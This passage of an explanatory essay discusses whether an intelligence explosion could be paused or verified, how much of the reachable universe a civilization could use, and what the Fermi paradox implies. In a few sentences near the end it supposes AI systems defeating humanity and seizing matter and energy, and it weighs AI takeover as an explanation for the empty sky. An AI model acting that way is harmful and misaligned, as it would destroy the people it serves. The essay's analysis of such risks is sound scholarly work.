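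A software-only loop would be especially hard to police because it would run on chips that companies already own. Counting the chips wouldn't show whether they are answering customers' questions or running a million AI researchers, so inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing. A loop that depended on robots building new factories would be much easier to see.

### The pressure to race

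Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone halves its pace, it loses its lead in a year. If it stops completely while the rival's research is running at ten times the ordinary pace, it loses its lead in about 18 days. A company that slows down alone therefore loses its lead fastest once an intelligence explosion has begun, which is also when a slowdown would matter most.

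The same applies to countries. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might threaten or attack it first to prevent this. Theft makes the problem worse. Lifland and colleagues think if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model. A rival might also fear that a government would use its powers to slow every company except a favourite.

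These pressures make a slowdown by one company or country unlikely to last, but they don't rule out one that everybody joins. Anthropic's offer to slow down if others verifiably did the same would make little sense if it only wanted to win the race. A company that expects its rivals to cheat will race, but it might stop if it could check on them. A joint slowdown therefore depends largely on having reliable verification methods before anybody needs them. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these methods in advance, since progress during an explosion would be too fast for ordinary policymaking.

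### Delay and permanent prevention

A successful pause would change the chance of a singularity soon far more than the chance that one ever happens. The earlier illustration gave about a 6% chance of a singularity before 2030 and an 80% chance of one ever happening. A complete 20-year pause would cut the first figure to zero but the second only to about 72%, if the 0.5% yearly risk of a permanent obstacle such as extinction continued. If people used the pause to halve that risk in later years, the second figure would return to about 80%.

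A pause might also make a later explosion more sudden. If companies kept doubling their stock of chips every year during a three-year pause, they could run eight times as many AI researchers when it ended, and the easy improvements to software would still be available. Avoiding this would mean limiting chips too, or letting software improve slowly in the meantime.

A permanent halt would be much harder to achieve than a pause. It would have to cover every country and survive wars, changes of government and generations of people who had never agreed to it. An agreement with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. The halt would have to restrict research on algorithms as well as the largest training runs, because if training efficiency kept tripling every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today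 would need only about 400 in five years. Stopping small groups from using a few hundred chips would require close surveillance of ordinary computing, and some participants in Field and colleagues' study thought that enforcing even red lines would probably take authoritarian control.

A speed limit would be enough to prevent a singularity forever, because a singularity is defined by its speed. This wouldn't require a permanent halt, and even the speed limit might not have to be permanent. As research uses up the available improvements, *r* should eventually fall below 1, after which a software loop could no longer run away even if the limit ended. Under a halt, the improvements would still be there for the first group that broke it.

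## How much of the universe a civilization could use

Whether or not AI progress explodes, physics limits how much of the universe a civilization from Earth could use. The limit depends on what counts as use. A civilization could land one small machine in every galaxy within reach and leave almost all the matter there unchanged. It could also capture the stars' light, or take matter apart to build machines and homes or to release the energy held in its mass.

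### Starlight and matter

The best-known scheme for capturing starlight comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson's *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), which describes what an old alien civilization might look like through a telescope. Dyson reasoned that a growing industry would eventually need all the light of its star and the mass of its largest planet. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere twice as far from the Sun as Earth is, would make a habitable shell two to three metres thick, with about two billion times Earth's surface area. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. No known material is strong enough for a rigid shell, so later designs use a swarm of collectors in separate orbits.

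The table compares humanity's present energy use with the starlight available at larger scales, using figures from *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021).

| Source of power | Watts | Multiple of humanity's present use |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present use | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 17,000 |
| All the Sun's light | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| All the starlight in the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
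| All the starlight within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 3 × 10³³ |

A civilization that captured every star's light would still have used very little matter. A thin swarm around the Sun needs about half the mass of Mercury, or about one twelve-millionth of the Sun's mass. Stars also turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their whole lives. Matter gives off 5.7% of its mass as light as it falls into a black hole, so a civilization that could use this light would get at least 57 times as much energy from the same mass as one that collected only starlight.

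Ord notes that 98% of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. Using "a large share" of the matter within reach therefore probably means using a large share of the remaining 2%.

How much computing a galaxy's energy can support also depends on when a civilization uses it. Erasing one bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the background radiation that fills space cools as space expands. In 500 billion years the radiation will be a trillion times colder, so the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computing. Ord treats this as an upper limit, since nobody knows whether hardware could work at such temperatures.

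### Why some galaxies are out of reach

The expansion of space is speeding up. Astronomers attribute this to dark energy, which fills space and, in the standard model, doesn't thin out as space grows. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with 54 other galaxies in the Local Group, but the distance from the Local Group to other groups keeps growing and will eventually double every 12 billion years.

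If distances are measured in present-day light-years, each distant galaxy stays at a fixed distance as space expands. On this scale, a beam of light that leaves Earth today covers one light-year in its first year, but only half a light-year per year once space has doubled in size, and a quarter after the next doubling. Like the doublings in Solomonoff's model, these shrinking steps add up to a finite total. If space doubled every 12 billion years from now on, the beam would never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 17 billion light-years away. Ord's more exact figure is 16.5 billion, because space is currently expanding a little faster than that.

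About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. About three of them pass out of reach forever each year. In about 150 billion years, only the Local Group will still be within reach.

This is the limit for light. A spacecraft that maintained 10% of the speed of light would get a tenth as far and reach only a thousandth as many galaxies. The limit also assumes that dark energy stays constant. If it thinned out quickly enough, a traveller could reach an unlimited number of galaxies. If it grew stronger, it would eventually tear galaxies apart. When Ord wrote, measurements were consistent with constant dark energy but couldn't rule out the alternatives.

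Other published counts differ from Ord's mostly because they measure different things. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, give 4.1 billion reachable galaxies. They counted only bright galaxies, which are a little under half as common as the galaxies in Ord's count. They also assumed probes that leave at 99% of the speed of light and gradually slow down, which covers little more than half of Ord's volume. Together these differences explain the gap. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), an essay whose author is not a physicist, uses 1 to 10 billion and leaves out most dwarf galaxies.

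Estimates of the number of stars agree less closely. Ord gives a range from 10²¹ to 10²³, which is wide partly because galaxies vary so much in size. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, and Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) uses 10²².

### Six hours of sunlight

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what it would take to send something to every reachable galaxy. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that machines will be able to do any task a person can do.

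Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, throw the material into space and make it into solar collectors, which beam more power back to the mine. They allowed five years to turn each load into working collectors, and assumed that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material and that half of the material is usable. On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors lifts enough material in five years to make several hundred more square kilometres. The machines finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years, removing most of it in the last four.

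The pace in those last four years is almost certainly too fast. If the other nine-tenths of the energy turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would have to be hotter than 10,000 °C, well above the Sun's surface temperature, to radiate it away. Keeping the surface below 1,000 °C would make the work take tens of thousands of years, unless the machines did nearly all the processing in space. Armstrong and Sandberg did list cooling the planet's core as a concern.

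The next component is the replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and other machines from whatever it finds. The paper assumes a mass of 30 grams. It supports the idea that something so small could work with the example of acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. Its cautious upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design for a self-copying space probe.

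Rockets that carry all their own fuel are very inefficient, so the probes would get their speed from fixed launchers such as coilguns, which use magnets to accelerate a projectile along a track. Each probe would need an engine only to brake at its destination. The table shows how long the finished swarm would take to supply the energy for all the launches.

| Braking engine | Launch mass | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies reached | Probes per galaxy | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
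|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |
| None (expansion slows the probe) | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 750 years |

(The launch masses are for 30-gram replicators.)

The paper's title comes from the fusion row. The times in the table are so short that the problem with Mercury hardly matters. A swarm a thousandth the size would need only a thousandth of the material, and it would power the fusion launches in about eight months. On arrival, each replicator would build its own swarm and send probes to the stars of its galaxy, so two or three generations of probes would reach nearly every star.

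The plan needs seven things that nobody can yet build. Four of them amount to machines that can do skilled work unaided:

- a mine and factory that keep enlarging themselves
- a workforce that assembles and steers the swarm
- a probe that can found an industry wherever it lands
- a repair system for a flight that may last billions of years

The other requirements are a launcher that can reach at least half the speed of light, an engine that can brake from that speed, and manufacturing precise enough to fit the beginnings of an industry into 30 grams. The 500-tonne replicator would not need manufacturing that precise. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that artificial intelligence and self-copying machines would plausibly be available within the next few millennia.

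### Braking, dust and heat

Armstrong and Sandberg were least sure about how a probe would brake. The fuel a rocket needs rises exponentially as its exhaust gets slower. If the exhaust of their fission rocket were a fifth slower than they assumed, the probe would have to weigh almost 1,000 tonnes instead of about 31. Sandberg later calculated that even a perfect rocket, which turned all its fuel into light, would have to weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload to stop from 87% of the speed of light, and about 20 times as much to stop from 99.5%. A probe might need less fuel if it braked against the magnetic field of the galaxy it was entering.

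A single collision with dust can destroy a probe. At these speeds, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. If the expected number of fatal collisions per probe is *n*, a civilization has to launch about eⁿ probes for one to arrive. On Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of the dust between galaxies, *n* is about 3.4 for the longest flights at 99% of the speed of light, so about 31 probes are enough, which they rounded up to 40.

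With three times as much dust, each galaxy would need about 29,000 probes, and the swarm could still launch all the one-kilogram probes in under two weeks. With ten times as much, the launches would take the swarm's whole output for about 800 million years. Dust hardly matters up to some density, but a slightly higher density makes long flights by unshielded probes impossible.

Dust is much thicker inside galaxies. In MIRI's *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), Sandberg said that dust completely blocks light in some directions within the plane of the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore suggested launching from staging points roughly ten thousand light-years outside the galaxy, which would add little time to the journey.

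Gas between the stars also heats the probe. According to Sandberg, a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A long, thin probe could go faster because it has a smaller front.

A launcher as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun would have to accelerate a probe at about 80,000 times Earth's gravity to reach 90% of the speed of light. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* therefore considers launchers hundreds of times as long, as well as heavier probes with 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and equipment per tonne of payload. It recommends sending 100 to 1,000 probes to each galaxy. Launching a trillion 50-tonne probes would take about six months of the Sun's total output, a trivial amount for a civilization with a Dyson swarm.

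A probe's speed strongly affects how far it can travel, because the expansion of space slows it as it coasts. Sandberg found that stopping to relaunch at full speed would greatly extend its reach. The table gives the share of the galaxies within reach of light that a civilization could settle. The last column assumes that probes stop and relaunch so often that expansion never slows them.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Coasting all the way | Relaunching often |
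|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 13% |
| 80% | 12% | 51% |
| 99% | 65% | 97% |

For probes travelling at 50% of the speed of light, one stop every billion years gives nearly all of the gain from stopping. A civilization with moderately fast probes could therefore settle a substantial share of the reachable universe if its settlements kept launching probes for billions of years.

### Kurzweil's 300 years

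Kurzweil (2002), in *The Intelligent Universe*, forecast something much faster, with intelligence nearly saturating the solar system during the 22nd century, meaning that the available matter and energy would be doing about as much computing as physics allows. He accepted that intelligence would then spread outwards slowly if nothing can outrun light. But he conjectured that if there were shortcuts such as wormholes, it could saturate the whole universe within 300 years.

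No experiment supports faster-than-light expansion. Kurzweil himself noted that the quantum experiments that seem to show faster-than-light effects transmit only randomness, not information. An expansion from Earth at the speed of light would extend 300 light-years in 300 years, while the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across.

The 300-year figure also comes from mixing units. Kurzweil extrapolated a thousandfold rise in computing per decade over thirty decades, which gives a factor of 10⁹⁰, and compared it with an estimate that the universe can hold 10⁹⁰ bits. The first number is a growth factor and the second is an amount of information, so the match between them doesn't support the 300-year figure.

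A civilization expanding outward can't grow exponentially for long. The volume its probes can reach grows with the cube of the time since launch (more slowly once the expansion of space matters), so each doubling takes at least 26% of the time already elapsed. After a century, the next doubling takes at least 26 years, and after a million years, it takes at least 260,000. However quickly a feedback loop transformed the solar system, the number of galaxies the civilization had settled would take longer and longer to double.

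### Law, cost and skill

The physicist Tom Murphy considers living in space a fantasy. In a November 2025 post on his blog, Do the Math, he guessed that people had demonstrated at most a thousandth of what it would take to live away from Earth. Even a colony that supported itself for decades on Mount Everest or ten metres under the sea would leave him far from convinced, and nobody has managed either.

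An astrophysicist wrote to Murphy arguing that anything the laws of nature allow will eventually happen. Murphy replied that physics allows about 10 to the power of 21.7 million different digital photographs of a modest size, and the universe will never contain more than a tiny fraction of them. This answers the astrophysicist, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone will settle other galaxies, because nobody is trying to produce one particular photograph, whereas a civilization could keep trying to launch probes until it succeeded.

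Murphy was also writing about people, and Armstrong and Sandberg's probes don't carry any. For the probes, the equivalent of his Everest colony would be a factory that could make a complete copy of itself from rock and sunlight. Nobody has built one either, so his demand for a demonstration is still fair.

Some of the barriers are physical laws, so no amount of skill will let a probe overtake light or catch a galaxy that has already passed out of reach. Physics also sets the minimum energy for a launch and the minimum fuel for braking with a rocket, but a civilization with even a small part of a swarm could supply both. Better measurements could settle how dense the dust is. Building a self-copying factory is a matter of skill, and living things show that such machines are possible.

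It is harder to judge whether a probe would last the journey. The Voyager probes have worked for more than 45 years since leaving Earth in 1977, but the longest flights would take tens of billions of years, roughly a billion times as long. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* suggests that a probe could carry raw material, make its own spare parts and run on uranium, which decays over billions of years. No law of physics forbids this, but the repair equipment would need repairs too. Stopping in galaxies along the way would shorten each flight to millions of years, which is still far longer than anything engineers have tested.

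Life has repaired and copied itself on Earth for more than three billion years, so it is possible to last billions of years in some form. But living things changed enormously over that time. Ord warns that a civilization's values could drift in the same way, and something with quite different aims might end up using the galaxies the civilization had set out to settle.

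## Does using the universe depend on a singularity?

The chance that a civilization from Earth ever uses a large share of the matter within its reach is an average over two kinds of future. If S means that a singularity happens at some time, however late, then:

P(use) = P(S) × P(use given S) + P(not S) × P(use given not S)

Suppose, for illustration, that P(S) is 0.5 and the chance of large-scale use after a singularity is 0.6. If the chance of large-scale use without a singularity is 0.1, the overall chance is 0.35, and raising P(S) by 0.1 adds 0.05 to it. If the chance without a singularity is 0.5, the overall chance is 0.55, and raising P(S) by 0.1 adds only 0.01.

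The difference between the chance of large-scale use with a singularity and the chance without one therefore measures how much the answer depends on a singularity. Someone who thinks the difference is small could completely change their mind about feedback loops and hardly change their view of the distant future. The difference could also be negative. If the chance of large-scale use were 0.4 with a singularity and 0.5 without one, a more likely singularity would make large-scale use less likely.

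"A civilization from Earth" includes one made of machines. If AI systems replaced people and then spread through the galaxies, that would count as use, however bad it was for people.

### Why there was no singularity

If a singularity never happens, something must prevent it. Returns to research might always be too weak, people might permanently limit the speed of progress, or a catastrophe might end civilization first, in which case nobody would use the galaxies either.

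Large-scale use of the universe is more likely with a singularity than without one, but part of that gap exists only because catastrophes prevent both. Suppose the 0.5 chance of no singularity consists of 0.2 for an early catastrophe and 0.3 for futures in which civilization survives, and that these surviving civilizations have a 0.5 chance of large-scale use. The chance of use given no singularity is then 0.15/0.5, or 0.3, compared with 0.6 given a singularity, so the gap is 0.3. Turning these surviving futures into ones with a singularity would raise the chance of use in them only from 0.5 to 0.6, which adds 0.03 to the total. Multiplying their 0.3 probability by the gap would give 0.09 instead. Anyone deciding whether to speed up or slow down AI should therefore compare the futures in which civilization survives.

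### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The best economic argument for a wide gap concerns population. In Charles Jones's equation, long-run growth needs a growing number of researchers. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens if the population shrinks. In the figures he used, women had an average of 1.8 children in the United States and 1.4 in Japan, while a stable population needs slightly more than two.

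He found that as the population shrinks, each generation adds fewer ideas, so knowledge and income per person approach a ceiling. He called this outcome the Empty Planet. If productivity starts out growing at 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, income per person would level off at about 2.7 times its present level, provided ideas did not get harder to find. If they get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, it would level off only 60–90% above today's. A population of eight billion falling by 1% a year would be down to one person in about 2,300 years.

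Jones also found that a government could make population and income grow without limit by paying people to have more children, if it acted early enough. He called this outcome the Expanding Cosmos. But once the stock of knowledge is very large relative to the population, one more person's ideas add little to it. In his main calibration, if society waits until productivity growth has fallen to about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

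An economy that stalls at two or three times today's income would be very unlikely to settle other stars. But Jones wrote that his results are not a forecast and gave several ways they could fail. One is that groups with many children might eventually make up most of the population. If 0.1% of people belonged to a group growing by 2% a year while everyone else declined by 1%, the group would outnumber the rest in about 230 years.

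AI could also keep producing ideas without a singularity. Even if a software-only loop fades, companies can still build more chips and run more AI researchers on them. Jones's argument therefore widens the gap mainly for futures in which machines never do much research. Such futures have become less likely since he wrote, though a strict and permanent ban on AI research could still produce one.

### How long ordinary growth can last

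Another argument for a wide gap is that steady growth is not a stable alternative to a singularity. In *This Can't Go On*, the writer Holden Karnofsky calculated that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. He concluded that growth will stagnate, explode or collapse, which seems to leave only stagnation or collapse if there is no explosion.

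Karnofsky is almost certainly right that growth at this rate can't last 8,200 years, but large-scale use of the universe doesn't require it to. He cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the Sun's total output within 1,400 years. A civilization with even a thousandth of that output could launch probes to other galaxies. Growth on Earth could then stagnate while the settlements founded by those probes kept spreading.

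The table shows how long ordinary growth would take to reach the Sun's output, using Ord's figures for energy and for galaxies passing out of reach. The last two columns give the chance of getting there without a permanent catastrophe, at two invented levels of yearly risk.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to match the Sun's output | Galaxies lost meanwhile | Chance of getting there at 0.1% risk a year | Chance at 0.01% risk a year |
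|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 1,400 | 4,000 | 25% | 87% |
| 1% | 3,100 | 9,000 | 4% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 31,000 | 93,000 | About 0 | 4% |

The 93,000 lost galaxies are less than a two-hundred-thousandth of those within reach, so losing them hardly matters. The yearly risk matters much more. Growth of 1% with a yearly risk of 0.1% gives the same 4% chance as growth of 0.1% with a yearly risk of 0.01%. The chance depends on the ratio of risk to growth, so a slow civilization can do as well as a fast one if its yearly risk is proportionately lower.

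Nobody knows what the yearly risk will be, and the danger may not build up steadily over time. An asteroid is about equally likely to hit Earth in any century, so a longer wait means more danger from asteroids. But a new kind of weapon might bring most of its danger when somebody first builds it. A slow civilization would face the same weapons as a fast one, with more time to prepare for each. If most of the danger is of this kind, slow progress is safer than the table suggests, and the gap is narrow or even negative.

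### The price of delay

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) had already compared the loss from delaying space settlement with the loss from failing at it. It begins by arguing for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. If civilizations instead ran simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

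Bostrom then argued that this isn't a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. For a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord estimates that cosmic expansion would take about 67 million years to carry 1% of the reachable galaxies out of range, which suggests Bostrom's figure is cautious.

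On the same exchange rate, a singularity that brought settlement forward by 10,000 years would offset a rise in risk of only a thousandth of a percentage point. A singularity therefore affects how much of the universe is used almost entirely by changing whether settlement happens at all.

Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed depends on counting people who don't yet exist. Someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway has a reason to want fast progress, because it might let people alive today live long enough to benefit. Bostrom mentioned a technological singularity as one way this could happen, and thought it would be overconfident to give such breakthroughs less than, say, a 1% chance within current lifetimes. Whether to count people who don't yet exist is a disagreement about what is good, and it affects the probability of large-scale use only if it changes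 how much risk people accept.

### A singularity followed by nothing

P(use given S) is also well below 1 in most plausible estimates, most obviously because people might destroy themselves and leave no successors. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely, and that it would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. The possible weapons they list include engineered diseases and insect-sized drones, which are small enough that one for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar.

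They also worry that decisions would not speed up as much as technology. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. But faster technology would also bring better defences, such as lamps that kill germs in indoor air, and AI advisers might help people decide well.

AI systems that defeated humanity would still exist afterwards, and they might gather matter and energy to pursue almost any goal they had. A disease that killed everybody, by contrast, would leave successors only if machines could already maintain the power stations and chip factories without human help. A catastrophe late in a singularity is therefore less likely to leave the universe unused than the same catastrophe early on.

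The survivors might also not want more resources. Bostrom notes that money adds less and less to a person's well-being once basic needs are met, and that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. He thinks advanced technology might change this by turning resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, which people may keep wanting more of. Some readers told Karnofsky that creativity could keep improving life without using more material, and he replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. If those readers were right, a civilization could keep getting richer without using the resources of other stars.

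Limited wants are a weak obstacle to expansion if many groups can act separately, since only one of them has to want to expand. If there are 20 groups and each independently has a 10% chance of sending probes, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If one group controls everything, the chance is 10%. How much of the universe gets used may depend less on what most people want than on whether any group can stop the others from expanding.

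Fear is another possible motive for staying at home. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, Kent (2011) suggested that selection on a cosmic scale might wipe out species that advertise themselves, or that intelligent species might keep quiet because they worry about this. A civilization with this worry would avoid building anything as conspicuous as a swarm of collectors around its star. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests another obstacle, that intelligent civilizations may be unable to sustain exponential expansion. But they could settle galaxies without exponential growth, which distance rules out anyway, as long as some settlements kept sending probes.

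### The race for the Solar System and beyond

Competition could push even reluctant countries or companies to expand into space. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so whoever built industry in space first could become far stronger than all their rivals without fighting. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which used a temporary lead in military technology to expand its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and kept most of the power it gained through several changes of regime.

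A singularity would make such a lead much more decisive. If industry doubled every month, a country a year ahead would have 4,096 times as much of it as its rival. At 2% annual growth, which doubles industry every 35 years, the leader would have only 2% more. With slow progress, several countries would probably reach space at about the same strength.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the race to continue beyond the Solar System. Star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely. Such a race makes expansion more likely, because a country that would rather wait can't be sure that its rivals will. It also makes war more likely. If one side wins outright before anyone has launched a probe, the number of groups falls from 20 to one, and the outcome depends on what the winner wants.

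They suggest considering an international agreement not to send settling probes out of the Solar System for now, or without widespread approval, so that people can first use AI to think about how to govern settlement. On Bostrom's arithmetic, even a 10,000-year pause would be worthwhile if it raised the eventual chance of success by more than a thousandth of a percentage point.

The danger is that a temporary ban might become permanent. Today it is very hard to enforce a ban forever, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could make it possible. A regime could copy its values exactly from one AI to the next, and countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if everyone who signed it came to regret it. The same technology could help people who want to expand keep their values stable over billions of years, which Ord doubted a civilization could do. A singularity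 may therefore make either a ban or an expansion last much longer.

### What the empty sky says about our chances

Any other civilizations should have faced the same obstacles, so not finding any is evidence of how hard those obstacles are to overcome. Crossing and settling a galaxy would take roughly 1 to 100 million years, according to *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, and the Milky Way's disc is about ten billion years old. Yet astronomers have seen no sign of other civilizations. Some people have concluded that civilizations must usually die or give up soon after reaching our stage. If so, the chance of using much of the universe is low with or without a singularity, and it hardly matters whether there is one.

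*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this conclusion comes from a mistake with averages. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying several factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins, using one best guess for each. In a simple example, each of nine factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives one civilization per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance that there are none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Letting each factor vary across its full range leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time, because a few very low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

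Real uncertainty is far wider than in the example, mostly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Using their own estimates of that uncertainty, Sandberg and colleagues calculated an average of 27 million detectable civilizations in the Milky Way, but a median of only 0.32. They then adjusted the result for different kinds of failure to detect other civilizations.

| Evidence taken into account | Chance that we are alone in the Milky Way | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
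|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Nobody within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The bottom row assumes that some civilizations would settle the galaxy if they existed. That is part of the question here, so the true figure is probably lower. But every row gives a substantial chance that nobody else is there.

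The lack of any sign of alien civilizations should most reduce the estimates people are least sure of. Accounting for this silence lowered the typical estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowered the typical estimate of how long civilizations last by half at most. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the silence is only very weak evidence that people will soon go extinct or that interstellar travel is impossible. Their conclusion would no longer hold if scientists came to know the odds of life and intelligence to within about seven powers of ten. Finding that life had begun independently on Mars would reduce the uncertainty, but later developments, such as complex cells or intelligence, might still be the rare ones.

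Explanations in which civilizations hide or die also have to apply to nearly all of them. If 99% of a million civilizations destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain, and one would be enough to settle the galaxy. Kent's explanation, that species are cautious, has the same problem unless someone dangerous is removing the incautious ones.

AI is an especially poor explanation for the empty sky. If civilizations usually built machines that destroyed them and went on to seize matter and energy, those machines would spread through the galaxy and be as visible as their makers would have been. AI could explain the empty sky only if, nearly every time, it killed its makers and then stayed at home or broke down. The empty sky is therefore little reason to think that a takeover by expanding AI is likely or unlikely, since it mostly shows that few civilizations got as far as building one.

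### Rivals who are too fast to see

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) drew a different conclusion from the same observations. They started from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early in the universe's history. They assumed that life has to get through several hard steps, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet lasts. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ.

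Hard steps that are completed in time tend to be evenly spaced, whatever their difficulty, so we can roughly estimate their number from Earth's history. Earth has about 5.4 billion years for these steps, from when it first became habitable to when it will no longer support complex life. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years into that period, which suggests about twelve steps. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests about four. Hanson and colleagues used six as a middle estimate.

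Small stars can burn for trillions of years. If advanced life requires six hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable a hundred times as long as Earth would be a trillion times as likely to produce it, and nearly all of that life would appear far in the future. They calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

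They propose that we are here so soon because a civilization like ours could not arise later. Some civilizations, which they call grabby, expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and stop anyone else from appearing there. Before long, grabby civilizations will have filled the universe. From the date we appeared, they estimate that such civilizations already control 40–50% of it. They argue that we don't see any because grabby civilizations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. Their light would reach us only a little before they did, so they have already taken most of the places from which they are visible.

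If this is right, it changes the answer more than any estimate of P(S). Hanson and colleagues expect that our descendants, if they expand, would meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each expanding civilization will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million is about 0.15% of the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable. A civilization from Earth could then never use a large share of the reachable universe, whatever happened with AI, although other civilizations would use most of it. It could still use nearly all of the galaxies left to it, and the question of whether that depends on a singularity would remain.

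Even with rivals at that distance, a slow start would lose little. If they arrive in 200 million years, starting 31,000 years late would reduce the volume that Earth's descendants could claim by less than 0.1%.

The argument relies on a single date and on treating people as typical of the civilizations that might expand. The puzzle also disappears if planets around small, long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, for instance because flares strip away their air. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life must arise much as it did on Earth, and that ocean worlds would avoid most of these problems. Sandberg and colleagues' figures still leave a large chance that there are no rivals, though those figures don't take our early date into account. The evidence isn't good enough to choose between the two pictures.

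Hanson's model does give one way to gauge humanity's chance of expanding into space. *Grabby Aliens*, a summary by his team, estimates that there is about one expanding civilization per million galaxies. Quiet civilizations like ours, which haven't expanded, are presumably more common, and the fewer there are for each expanding one, the better our chance of expanding. When a member of the team asked his Twitter followers, the median answer implied about a 40% chance that humanity will expand. Under the model, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every expanding one if even one other quiet civilization has existed in the Milky Way. Finding the ruins of one there should therefore make us much less confident that humanity will ever expand, with or without a singularity.
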